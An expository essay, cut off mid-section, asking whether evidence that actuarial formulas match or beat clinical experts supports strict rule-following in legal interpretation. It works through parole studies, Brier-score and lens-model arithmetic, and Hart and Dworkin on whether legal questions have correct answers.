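# Judging Legal Interpretation Without an Outcome to Check It Against

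## Experts, formulas and the reading of legal texts

Legal interpretation means deciding what a statute, contract or other legal text requires in a particular case. Judges, lawyers and officials do this, and people increasingly ask AI systems to do it too. Anyone who relies on human or AI interpreters has reason to ask how often they get the law right.

Psychologists have asked the same question about other experts for about a century. They take an expert's predictions (this prisoner will break parole, this student will fail), wait for the results and count how many were right. Then they do the same for a formula that predicts the same results. The formula usually does as well as the expert and often does better. This comparison depends on a later result that settles who was right, and a reading of a statute has no such result. It is therefore unclear how far the finding supports telling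 legal interpreters to stick to the rule even when a case seems special.

### Clinical and actuarial judgment

The research compares two ways of combining evidence, the clinical method and the actuarial method. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes the clinical method as human judgment that rests on informal contemplation and sometimes on discussion with others. A parole officer who reads a file and forms a view is using this method. The actuarial method uses a fixed formula whose weights come from past outcome rates, as an insurer's tables do.

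Actuarial formulas are one kind of mechanical procedure. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, uses "mechanical" for any step-by-step procedure that a computer could carry out, and gives the income threshold for a tax credit as an example. The threshold is not actuarial because it isn't based on a count of how past cases turned out. Legal rules are generally like the threshold, mechanical but not actuarial.

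To compare the two methods, researchers need a criterion, meaning a recorded outcome that is independent of the judgments they score against it. For a parole prediction, the criterion is the record of whether the prisoner later violated parole.

### From parole tables to meta-analyses

The sociologist Ernest Burgess made one of the first such comparisons, for the Illinois parole board, and published it in 1928. *Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931), a Minnesota study that borrowed his method, describes it. Burgess went through the files of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois institutions and recorded 21 factors for each man, including his offence, criminal record and work history. For each factor, he then calculated how often the men in each subclass had violated parole. At Joliet prison the overall rate was 28.4%, but it was 44.4% for men with no work record and 12.2% for men who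 had worked regularly. A man earned one point for every factor on which his subclass had a violation rate below the prison's average, and Burgess added up the points, giving every factor the same weight.

In four broad bands, the totals for the 1,000 Joliet men came out like this:

| Points | Men in the band | Number who violated parole | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | 208 | 4 | 2% |
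| 10 to 13 | 395 | 79 | 20% |
| 7 to 9 | 287 | 126 | 44% |
| 6 or fewer | 110 | 76 | 69% |

No single factor was decisive, yet the total separated the men sharply.

Two prison psychiatrists had also made predictions. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a passage in which the psychologist Paul Meehl reports that their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the formula. Their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. Recht instead gives the formula 86% and 51%. Both pairs of figures for the formula follow from the Joliet table but use different cut-offs. Recht's pair counts ten points or more as a prediction of success, and with that cut-off the formula at least equals both psychiatrists on both kinds of prediction. The formula does worse than they do on successes and much better on failures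 if the cut-off is seven points, which produces Meehl's pair.

The comparison was not quite fair to either side. The psychiatrists could call a man doubtful, and Burgess did not report how often they did so, which probably made them look more accurate than they were. The formula had the advantage of being scored on the same men whose records had produced it. Vold also objected that official records miss violations that never come to official notice, and that labels such as "hobo" or "ne'er-do-well" are so vague that a second person would probably have sorted the men differently. He proposed to answer all these objections by trying the method on new parolees to see whether it worked, a test that is possible in any subject that keeps producing outcomes.

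Meehl turned scattered studies of this sort into a general question with the 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. It covered 16 to 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinical ones or better. One of these studies, by Theodore Sarbin, compared predictions of the grades of 162 university freshmen. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counselors had the same two numbers, along with an interview, further test scores and an eight-page form the student had filled in. The two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy.

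In 1954 Meehl thought it was too early to generalize the finding broadly. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in training, a return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis. Recht adds that Meehl limited the claim to questions with a short list of possible answers and considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones.

Later reviews had far more material. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. In Recht's breakdown of its 136 predictions, the formula was better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46%, the two methods were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in under 6%. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions.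 Recht reports that 52% of them favoured the statistical method, 38% showed comparable performance and 10% favoured the clinicians.

So "match or beat" is the accurate phrase, and much of the evidence shows formulas matching clinicians rather than beating them. The online notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) makes a stronger claim, that there are no known cases in which clinicians reliably outperform actuarial methods. This is compatible with the 6% and the 10% if the clinicians' wins do not repeat. The notebook's author could not decide how to reconcile the findings on actuarial methods with separate experiments that find people judge well when they meet familiar problems in their natural form.

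The quality of the older studies is also a reasonable concern. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the systematic reviews that had concluded that structured judgments of risk were better than unstructured ones. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological limitations. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for experts' unstructured judgments. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), a stricter review by the same team, included only studies that compared the two directly. These 31 studies covered 45,673 judgments of the risk that someone would offend. The tools still predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, even after allowing for the risk of bias.

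### The broken leg

The standard objection to relying on formulas is that an expert can notice what a formula leaves out. Meehl gave the best-known example. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for broken legs, so it still gives a 90% chance, while anyone who knows about the leg will rightly put the chance near zero. A broken-leg exception is a case in which a rare, decisive fact that the formula omits justifies overriding it.

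Meehl accepted that such cases exist, but experts also see broken legs where there are none. In a study by Melton that Meehl also described, fourteen counselors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were not significantly better. Counselors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own tended to do worse than if they had copied it, though the statistical support was borderline. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* reports the same pattern more generally and suggests that experts give their own judgment too much weight and the statistics too little.

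Meehl therefore argued that when a clinician insists a case is different, we should count how often the clinician is right on such occasions, and follow the table if its rate is higher.

### An ambulance in the park

In an old example from legal philosophy, a town ordinance bans vehicles from the park, and an ambulance drives in to reach someone who has collapsed. Has the driver broken the law?

The ban is a rule because it specifies in advance which fact decides the result, here whether the thing entering the park is a vehicle. The council could instead have enacted a standard, such as "nobody may use the park in a way that unreasonably disturbs others." A standard requires the decision-maker to make an evaluation, in this case of what counts as unreasonable on a quiet Tuesday or during a concert.

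The rule is easy to apply to most of what comes through the gate. A delivery van is a vehicle and a pair of shoes is not. An electric scooter is less clear, and may present a hard case. A hard case is a legal question on which competent lawyers still disagree after reading the same materials, in this example the ordinance and everything else that bears on it.

The ambulance driven into the park is a vehicle on any ordinary understanding, so an interpreter who thinks the driver did nothing unlawful has to find a reason why the ban does not apply. The reason might be that the council's purpose was to keep visitors safe, or that another law gives emergency crews a right of way. If the reason is good, the ambulance is a valid exception, which is a case that falls within a legal rule's words but to which the rule does not apply when the law is read correctly. Otherwise, the interpreter has failed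 to apply the law, even if the result is welcome. If lawyers disagree about whether the reason is good, the exception is itself a hard case.

The ambulance and the professor's broken leg are both unusual facts that a general statement leaves out, and either may tempt a sensible person to set the statement aside. But by Saturday anyone can find out whether the professor went to the movies. After the ambulance has left the park, the patient may recover, the police may fine the driver and a court may cancel the fine. The patient's recovery is not evidence of what the ordinance required. The court's decision is more relevant, but it is another interpretation of the same ordinance. A prediction of what the court will do could be checked against its decision, but it would not answer the driver's question, which was what the ordinance required.

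### The argument from formulas to rules

The case for carrying the psychologists' lesson into law runs as follows.

1. Formulas match or beat experts when researchers score both. (Needs a criterion.)
2. Experts who are free to override a formula do so too often. (Needs a criterion.)
3. Legal interpreters resemble those experts, and the legal rule in front of them resembles the formula. (Needs a criterion in part.)
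4. So an interpreter, human or machine, should apply the rule as written and distrust its own exceptions. (Needs whatever the premises need.)

Researchers can check the first premise against outcomes such as parole records and student grades. It is well supported in the fields where they have tested it, although Recht argues that scoring by averages makes the formula succeed almost by definition.

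The second premise depends on the words "too often", which mean that overriding loses more correct answers than it gains. The students' grades showed whether this was true of Melton's counselors. In law, a researcher could count how often interpreters make exceptions to the vehicle ban and find that some make many more than others. But to say that any of them makes too many, the researcher would have to know which exceptions were valid.

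The third premise combines two comparisons. Researchers can check part of the first by observing whether interpreters weigh materials informally, disagree with one another and feel sure of their exceptions. But the argument also requires that interpreters go wrong in the way the counselors did, which is a claim about accuracy.

The comparison between the legal rule and the formula is weaker. Burgess's point scale deserved a parole board's attention because of the figures in its right-hand column. The vehicle ban has no such figures. It binds the driver because the council enacted it, whether or not anyone has collected data. Making the interpreter an AI does not by itself strengthen the comparison. A program can be mechanical in Recht's sense without being actuarial. Its readings of law could be actuarial only if somebody supplied a record of which past readings were correct.

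There are other reasons for applying rules as written. People can plan around a rule that officials apply predictably, and a council may be entitled to have its words followed even when they work badly. These reasons may be good, but they do not depend on a criterion or on the parole studies, so someone who relies on them is no longer arguing from the success of formulas.

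## What the recorded outcome does in the case for formulas

The argument from formulas to rules begins with a comparison that requires a criterion, meaning a recorded outcome. Recht sets out the comparison as a short piece of decision theory, and the algebra shows the step where someone has to look up what happened.

### Recht's derivation

Meehl asked a narrower question than people tend to remember. Each prediction was about what would happen to a person if someone took a particular action, such as granting parole. There were only a few possible outcomes, usually just yes and no. The expert and the formula had the same machine-readable data. An expert might help produce the data, for instance by recording a patient's facial expressions, but Meehl compared only ways of combining the data afterwards. He scored the expert and the formula on their average performance over many cases.

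Under these conditions, each person i has a record x_i, which for a parolee might contain age, offence and work history. A method uses the record to make a prediction p_i between 0 and 1. Later there is an outcome y_i, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 otherwise. A scoring function S(p, y), which the researchers choose in advance, measures how far off the prediction was. The method's result is its average score over all N people, and lower is better:

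S_avg = (1/N) Σ S(p_i, y_i)

The next step is to group people by their records. Two people with the same record must get the same prediction, because the method has nothing else to go on. Let n_x be the number of people with record x, and let q_x be the fraction of them whose outcome was 1. The average then becomes:

S_avg = Σ_x (n_x/N) · [q_x · S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q_x) · S(p(x), 0)]

The bracket no longer contains terms for individuals, only p, the scoring function and the outcome rate q_x. For each kind of record, the best prediction is the value of p that makes the bracket smallest. With the Brier score, a common choice, S is (p − y)², so the bracket is q_x(p − 1)² + (1 − q_x)p². This is smallest when p equals q_x, so the best prediction for a group is the rate at which the outcome occurs in it.

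Nobody knows q_x beforehand, so the actuary estimates it from past cases and assumes that new cases will resemble them. If they don't, an expert who relies on past experience has the same problem.

Recht calls the result "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines which procedure is best. In a group where 30% reoffend, the best forecast under the Brier score is 0.30 for everyone. If the score counts correct yes-or-no answers, the best answer is "will not reoffend" for everyone, which is right 70% of the time. If missing a reoffender is penalised five times as heavily as a false alarm, the best answer is "will reoffend" for everyone. In all three cases, the group's reoffending rate determines the best answer, without any thought about the individual. Recht describes the game as rigged because scoring people by averages favours the method that predicts averages.

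"Rigged" is a little strong, because the derivation proves only that no method limited to the record x can do better than the outcome rate for x. It doesn't prove that a formula fitted to a few hundred old cases will come close to that rate, or that an expert who knows more than x must do worse than the formula. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the clinicians knew more than the formula, and the formula never had more data than they did. The clinicians' failure to benefit from the extra information is an empirical finding, and researchers needed outcomes to discover it.

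### A hundred parolees

Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. A clerk with an actuarial table forecasts a 0.30 probability of reoffending for each of them. The Brier loss is 0.49 for each of the 30 who reoffend and 0.09 for each of the 70 who don't, for an average of 0.21.

An expert who thinks the men differ forecasts 0 for half of them and 0.6 for the rest, so the average forecast is still 0.30. If the expert sorts the men no better than chance, about 15 of the reoffenders will be in each half, and the loss will be 0.30.

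But the expert may have noticed something that the records omit. If all 30 reoffenders are in the half of the men with a forecast of 0.6, the expert's loss falls to 0.12, well below the clerk's. The expert beats the clerk only if at least 23 of the 30 are in that half. We can therefore tell whether the expert saw real broken legs or imaginary ones by counting the reoffenders in each half.

Now delete the column of the file that records who reoffended.

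| | With the outcome column | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate, q_x | 0.30 | undefined |
| Clerk's loss | 0.21 | undefined |
| Expert's loss, if the sorting was random | 0.30 | undefined |
| Better forecaster | the clerk | undefined |

Without the recorded outcomes, we have only the records and two columns of forecasts. We can still see that the clerk treated identical records identically and the expert did not. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a clerk who forecast 0.90 for every man would be just as consistent and would have a loss of 0.57.

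A legal interpreter's file has no recorded outcomes to begin with. If 100 ambulances entered the park in the same circumstances, one official might rule that the vehicle ban applies to all of them, and another might exempt half. The file would contain the circumstances and the rulings, but no later event would add a record of what the ordinance required. A diligent clerk might still be able to fill in the outcomes missing from the parolees' file, because each man either reoffended or did not.

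### The lens model

Psychologists often measure accuracy as a correlation rather than a loss. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, splits that correlation into parts. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled five decades of studies that used it. In a typical study, a person judges many cases from a set of cues, such as test scores. The researchers fit one linear formula that predicts the person's judgments from the cues and another that predicts the criterion from the same cues. The two formulas are related like this:

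r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the person's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the person weights the cues in the way that best predicts the criterion.
- R_e is the correlation between the criterion and the formula for it, and measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
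- R_s is the correlation between the judgments and the formula for them, and measures how consistently the person applies a set of weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It may be above zero if the person uses a cue that the researchers left out, or combines the cues in some useful way that a linear formula misses.

Across 259 sets of judging conditions, the averages were 0.55 for r_a, 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and 0.05 for C. People lost roughly a fifth of the possible accuracy for each of three reasons: the outcome was only partly predictable (R_e), their weights were somewhat wrong (G), and they applied those weights inconsistently (R_s).

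Without a criterion, researchers cannot fit the second formula or calculate R_e. They also cannot calculate G, C or the accuracy r_a, since each compares something about the person with something about the criterion. They can still estimate R_s and the weights the person seems to use.

R_s alone puts no limit on accuracy. If an official is perfectly consistent, R_s is 1, so the second half of the equation is zero and accuracy equals G times R_e. An official who exempted all red vehicles and no others from the park ban would be perfectly consistent.

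Consistent judges also tended to be accurate in these studies, with a correlation of 0.52 between R_s and r_a. Karelaia and Hogarth could calculate that correlation only because they had criteria. It doesn't justify using consistency as a rough stand-in for accuracy in law, because it comes from tasks in which people's weights were mostly good, and nobody knows whether legal interpreters' weights are good. The finding that a formula copied from a judge's own habits often predicts better than the judge also depends on having a criterion, since "better" there means closer to the criterion.

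Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies that had no criterion data. They also left out research on conflict in which the "criterion" for one person was other people's judgments. Most answer keys proposed for law are also other people's judgments, so studies using them would have been left out for the same reason.

### Weights, rankings and overrides

The most familiar use of outcomes is to set a formula's weights, but this is also the use a formula can most easily do without. Burgess's parole scale, for example, gave every factor the same weight. Grove and Meehl describe a 30-item scale that Wittman published in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman chose the weights by judgment, based on the importance earlier studies had given each item. Some items were as vague as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character.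 The scale was still right about roughly 81% of the 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff. Grove and Meehl also cite studies in which equal weights, or even randomly scrambled ones, do remarkably well.

A lawyer could draw up a points scale for exceptions to the vehicle ban without any recorded outcomes, and it might be a good one, but it would be hard to tell. Wittman could rank the scale for patients above the psychiatrists because someone later recorded how the patients had fared. Grove and Meehl think any clinic can run such a test cheaply, by carrying on as usual while a trainee or clerk tallies hits and misses over a few hundred cases. A law office could have a clerk keep the same tally, but someone would have to tell the clerk which readings of the ban were correct.

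Recorded outcomes also let researchers check whether experts are right to override a formula. Grove and Meehl show how with simple arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a formula each answer yes or no in 1,000 cases and agree in 800. They are right equally often in those 800, so any difference in accuracy must come from the other 200, where exactly one of them is right each time. If the expert is right in 80 of these and the formula in 120, the formula's overall accuracy is four percentage points higher. So whenever the expert is less accurate overall, the expert's departures from the formula must have been wrong more often than right.

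Grove and Meehl noticed a gap in this reasoning. Some of the 200 disagreements are deliberate overrides, in which the expert thinks there is a broken leg. Others happen only because the expert weighs the ordinary facts badly or unevenly. Suppose that 30 were deliberate and the expert was right in 20 of them, while the other 170 were slips and the expert was right in 60. The expert would still be right in only 80 of the 200 cases, fewer than the formula, but an order to stop making deliberate overrides would result in ten fewer correct answers. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. To do so, researchers would have to record the expert's reason as well as the outcome in each case.

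Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, audited bail judges' overrides of an algorithm's recommendations in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges see the recommendation, then decide whether to release the defendant before trial. By law, they must consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant fails to appear in court or is arrested for a new crime, so there is an agreed outcome to score them on.

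The outcome was missing for many defendants, because someone in jail cannot miss a court date. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others, so Angelova and colleagues could use the lenient judges' cases to estimate what the stricter judges' detainees would have done. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look bad merely for being lenient.

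On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The 10% who beat the algorithm resembled their colleagues in demographics, politics and years on the bench, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. It would have been hard to pick them out by reputation or seniority. This is good evidence that people with legal training override too often when they forecast behaviour, but also that a blanket ban on overrides would stop a few who do it well. Angelova and colleagues scored the judges on what defendants did, so the results are not evidence of how well the same judges read statutes.

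### How experts learn

Experts need outcomes too. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to settle when people should trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein, from an opposing school of research, had studied firefighters and others whose quick decisions were often excellent. To their surprise, they agreed on most points.

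In their account, intuition is recognition. A nurse in a neonatal unit senses that a baby is developing an infection, sometimes before the blood test is positive, because the baby resembles others the nurse has seen. Such a feeling is a skill only if two conditions hold. The surroundings must contain valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable link to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Infected babies soon become visibly ill, so the nurse finds out whether the feeling was right. Long-range political forecasters get late, sparse and ambiguous feedback.

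Feeling confident in a judgment can't replace feedback on whether it was right. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. He still felt certain after seeing the figures, and without them he would have had no reason to doubt that feeling.

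Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing between patients, and the hunches came true because this spread the disease. An interpreter of law may be in a similar position. If a senior official's reading of the park ordinance becomes the whole department's practice, the official will see it confirmed every day, even if it is wrong.

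Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed court judges, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the professions with poor expert performance, and livestock judges, test pilots and accountants among those with good performance. By itself, this is weak evidence about legal interpretation, because judges do many things and Kahneman and Klein stress that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Their two conditions are more informative. On their account, a judge who exempts the ambulance is poorly placed to develop an intuition for valid exceptions, because she may hear a year later that an appeal court disagreed, or may never hear anything.

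The lack of a criterion therefore doesn't support trusting experienced lawyers over formulas. Kahneman and Klein list "a reliable and measurable criterion" among the conditions for building an algorithm, and their condition for trusting an expert's intuition requires something very similar. If legal interpretation has no such criterion, researchers can't show that a formula is better than an expert, but the expert has also had no good opportunity to become better than the formula.

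### Rearrest and reoffending

Someone might object that the psychologists never had proper criteria either. Researchers don't observe reoffending directly, so they use rearrest, reconviction or a return to prison as substitutes. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) point out in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* that developers both train and test risk tools on these substitutes. If they are good enough for judging parole predictions, perhaps some substitute is also good enough for judging legal interpretation.

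The recorded outcomes are loose substitutes for what people did. The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) reports that, within five years of leaving prison in 34 American states in 2012, 71% of people had a new arrest, 54% had a new conviction and 46% had gone back to prison. In Recht's notation, these are three values of q_x for the same people, and so three different best forecasts. Each measure mixes what a person did with how officials responded. For example, some people return to prison because they missed a meeting or failed a drug test.

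The errors affect some offenses and groups more than others. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, note that arrests for rape are rare, so a tool trained on rearrests may rate sex offenders as safer than they are. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, treats the likelihood of rearrest as the risk of reoffending and so amplifies the racial bias in arrest data.

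Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out when using a substitute for the true outcome matters for a formula. If the substitute differs from the true outcome only by random error unrelated to anything in the record, extra information still helps, as it would with a perfect criterion. If the error is systematic, extra information can make predictions of the true outcome worse. Suppose two men have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where there are many more police. He probably committed fewer offences, since each was more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, he is less likely than the other man to offend again but more likely to be rearrested. A formula that includes neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better and crimes worse.

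A formula trained on arrests may beat a psychiatrist partly because it is better at predicting what the police will do, which weakens the case for formulas somewhat. But formulas have also done clearly better than people at predicting college grades, throat infections and job turnover, where the recorded outcome is much closer to what we want to predict.

More importantly, the objection overlooks that the arresting officer responds to something that happened after the psychiatrist's forecast, usually without having seen it, so the psychiatrist can turn out to be wrong. This separation makes a flawed record usable as a criterion, and researchers worry when it is missing. In Wittman's study, a staff meeting at the hospital decided how well each patient had recovered. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's earlier predictions influenced those decisions, which would have made the psychiatrists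 look more accurate than they were. A return to prison for breaking parole conditions raises a similar concern if the officials who send the man back have read his risk score.

Researchers can also check a substitute against other evidence about the same behaviour. Some older studies of drug courts asked participants what offences they had committed and got results largely comparable to the official records. In medicine, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined formulas that pick patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. They compared the formulas' choices with a more direct measure of need, whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases the following year. A formula with 128 predictors picked more of the sick patients than one with 150, because the larger one included past spending and demographic details that predicted cost better than they predicted illness.

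For the park ordinance, the obvious substitute for a recorded outcome is a list of fines and court rulings. A researcher who doubted the list could compare it with lawyers' opinions or rulings from other towns, but those are also interpretations of legal texts.

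## Whether legal questions have correct answers

People who write about AI and law often say that law has no ground truth, a machine-learning term for the answers that count as correct when scoring a system. This claim can mean three different things, with different consequences for measuring how often an interpreter is right.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) make three claims about correct answers in law in *Generative Misinterpretation*, which argues that large language models are not yet fit to interpret statutes and contracts for judges. They write that contested terms have no well-defined right answers to test against. They also say legal meaning has "no accessible source of ground truth", which suggests that a truth exists but is out of reach. Finally, they argue that nobody can choose among methods of measuring meaning without first adopting a theory of how courts should interpret.

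| Claim | The ambulance in the park | Effect on scoring |
|---|---|---|
| There is no correct answer | The law leaves open whether the ban applies | Neither reading is an error |
| There is an answer, but no independent access to it | One reading is right, but only more interpretation can suggest which | One reading is an error that nobody can record |
| There are rival measures of correctness | The ban applies if the council's words decide, and does not if its purpose decides | The same reading is right by one answer key and wrong by another |

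### The case for indeterminacy

The American legal realists, lawyers and scholars most active in the 1920s and 1930s, argued that the law often fails to settle a case. The philosopher Brian Leiter has restated their view more precisely. He starts with the reasons a lawyer may legitimately use: sources such as statutes and past decisions, and accepted ways of deriving rules from those sources, classifying the facts, and reasoning from rules and facts to a decision. The law on a point is indeterminate if these reasons could justify any outcome, and underdeterminate if they could justify more than one outcome but not every outcome.

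The realist Karl Llewellyn supplied some of the best evidence in 1950, when he listed 28 pairs of accepted but opposing maxims for reading statutes. In one pair, the first maxim requires a court to give effect to plain language, and the second allows it not to if a literal reading would defeat the statute's purpose. The ambulance driver's prosecutor can cite the first maxim and the defence can cite the second. If both are legitimate and there is no further legal reason to prefer one, the law justifies both a conviction and an acquittal.

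The chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* in Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) explains why even careful drafting leaves gaps. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in every case. A council that bans vehicles from a park is thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and has decided that quiet matters more than letting those in. If it never thought of a child's electric toy car, it has not decided whether quiet also matters more than the child's fun. An official who rules on the toy car has to make that decision rather than find one the council already made.

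Leiter reads the realists as claiming that the law is indeterminate only in a limited range of cases, such as those that reach appeal courts. The Critical Legal Studies movement, which began in the 1970s, went further and held that legal materials can justify any result in any case. Yablon, a law professor who examined the movement's claim, expected many litigators to sympathise with it, because they are used to using legal doctrine to defend almost any position. But their experience is weak evidence for the claim, because the law is indeterminate only if such arguments are good enough to justify a decision. A lawyer paid to argue that a delivery van is not a vehicle will find something to say, but hardly anyone would think the argument justified a decision.

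If the toy car case has no correct answer, an examiner who accepts only one answer is measuring agreement with the examiner. A fair answer key would accept either ruling on the toy car but still mark down an interpreter who let the delivery van in. An examiner could also grade the reasons. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes a 1956 paper in which Hart treated discretion as a constrained decision that requires reasons, midway between arbitrary choice and applying a determinate rule. On this view, an official who weighed quiet against play and one who tossed a coin could reach the same permissible result, but only the first would have exercised discretion well. Grading their reasons would require further judgment, though.

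### Dworkin's right answers

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, defended the right-answer thesis, which holds that nearly every legal question has one right answer, even in hard cases. To explain what makes an answer right, Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with unlimited time, learning and skill. Hercules looks for the set of principles that best fits and justifies all of a community's legal practice, including its constitution, statutes and past decisions, and decides the case as those principles require.

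Hercules would read much more than the ordinance to decide the ambulance case. Other laws may let emergency crews run red lights, and courts may have excused people who broke minor regulations to save a life. He would ask whether these laws and rulings make better sense if minor regulations allow exceptions for rescues, or if such regulations bind everyone until the council amends them.

Dworkin counts such principles as part of the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism* explains that, on this kind of theory, moral principles give statutes and decisions their effect on people's rights. So when Llewellyn's maxims conflict, there are still legal reasons for choosing between them, because Hercules can ask which maxim has the better principle behind it in that case.

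One of Dworkin's arguments is about fairness. People go to court to claim what they think they are already entitled to. If the judge invents the answer, the loser is held liable for breaching a duty that did not exist when they acted. Hart later replied that in a hard case there was no settled law for the loser to have relied on, which seems a good answer to much of the complaint.

Dworkin's other main argument is that disagreement does not prove that a legal question has no correct answer. Someone who cannot tell which side has the better case should say "I don't know", because the claim that neither side does needs its own support. Dworkin thinks an exact tie would be rare in a legal system with thousands of statutes and decisions, since so much bears on each question.

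This argument shows that disagreement among lawyers does not by itself establish indeterminacy. But Llewellyn and Hart also described how legal materials can fail to settle a question. Hercules's method also depends on a comparison that may have no correct result. Suppose one set of principles fits 95% of a town's past decisions and a morally better set fits 85%. There is a right answer only if there is a truth about how much fit is worth giving up for better principles. Dworkin thought there was, but someone who doubts it will still think the law leaves the question open, not just difficult.

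The dispute makes only a limited difference to scoring. Dworkin accepted that able judges would disagree about what Hercules, his imaginary ideal judge, would decide, and that neither side could demonstrate that it was right. Even if every hard case has a correct answer, scorers have no authoritative way to establish what it is.

### Hart's scorer

Hart argues that the highest court's answer to a legal question can be final and still be wrong, so the law is not simply whatever the court says it is. He compares the court to a scorer in a game. Players can often manage without an official scorer, because they apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, they settle disputes faster, and in one sense the score is now whatever the scorer says it is. But the scorer's job is still to apply the same scoring rule. If a cricket scorer records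 a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts towards the result even though the scorer made a mistake.

Hart contrasts cricket with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer decides. The scorer in that game could not make a mistake, and players who talked about the score could only be predicting the next ruling. In cricket, a player who says "that wasn't a run" is applying the same rule as the scorer, and a contrary ruling does not prove the player wrong.

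A supreme court's decision, like a cricket scorer's, can be final and still mistaken, as it would be if the court held that an ordinary delivery van was not a vehicle. Judges have a particular reason to accept this, because they treat the legal rule as something they could get wrong. A lawyer advising a client may be predicting what the court will do, but judges deciding a case are not trying to predict their own decision.

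However, nothing in the legal system would record the mistake. Hart observes that calling a supreme court's decision wrong changes nobody's rights or duties. The van driver would pay no fine and the file would show an acquittal, just as if the court had been right, so nobody could identify the court's errors from its files. If the council later amended the ordinance to mention vans, the amendment would show that the council disliked the result but accepted that the decision had been valid.

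Errors are usually harder to catch in legal interpretation than in the cricket example. The spectators could see that the batsman stayed put, and today a recording would show it. In the van case, nobody disputes what came through the gate, so a recording wouldn't help. We can call the court mistaken because practically everyone who speaks the language agrees that a van is a vehicle. Speakers don't agree to that extent about the electric scooter, so a critic of a ruling on scooters can offer only a competing interpretation.

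A court's mistake about the law can also become the law. Unlike a scorer's rulings, many courts' decisions are precedents that later courts must follow. Suppose that the scooter question has a correct answer, that scooters are not vehicles, and that the supreme court rules that they are. An official who called scooters vehicles the day before the ruling was wrong under the law at the time, but one who did so the day after would be right. Checking an answer against a court's ruling is therefore unreliable because the ruling can change which answer is correct, just as the physician spread typhoid while checking for it.

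### What would make a method correct

Researchers might be able to avoid marking individual answers by establishing which method of interpretation is correct and grading interpreters on how faithfully they follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* lists textualism, originalism, intentionalism and purposivism among the leading methods. Roughly, textualism gives priority to the words of the law, originalism to what it meant when it was adopted, intentionalism to what the lawmakers intended and purposivism to the law's purpose.

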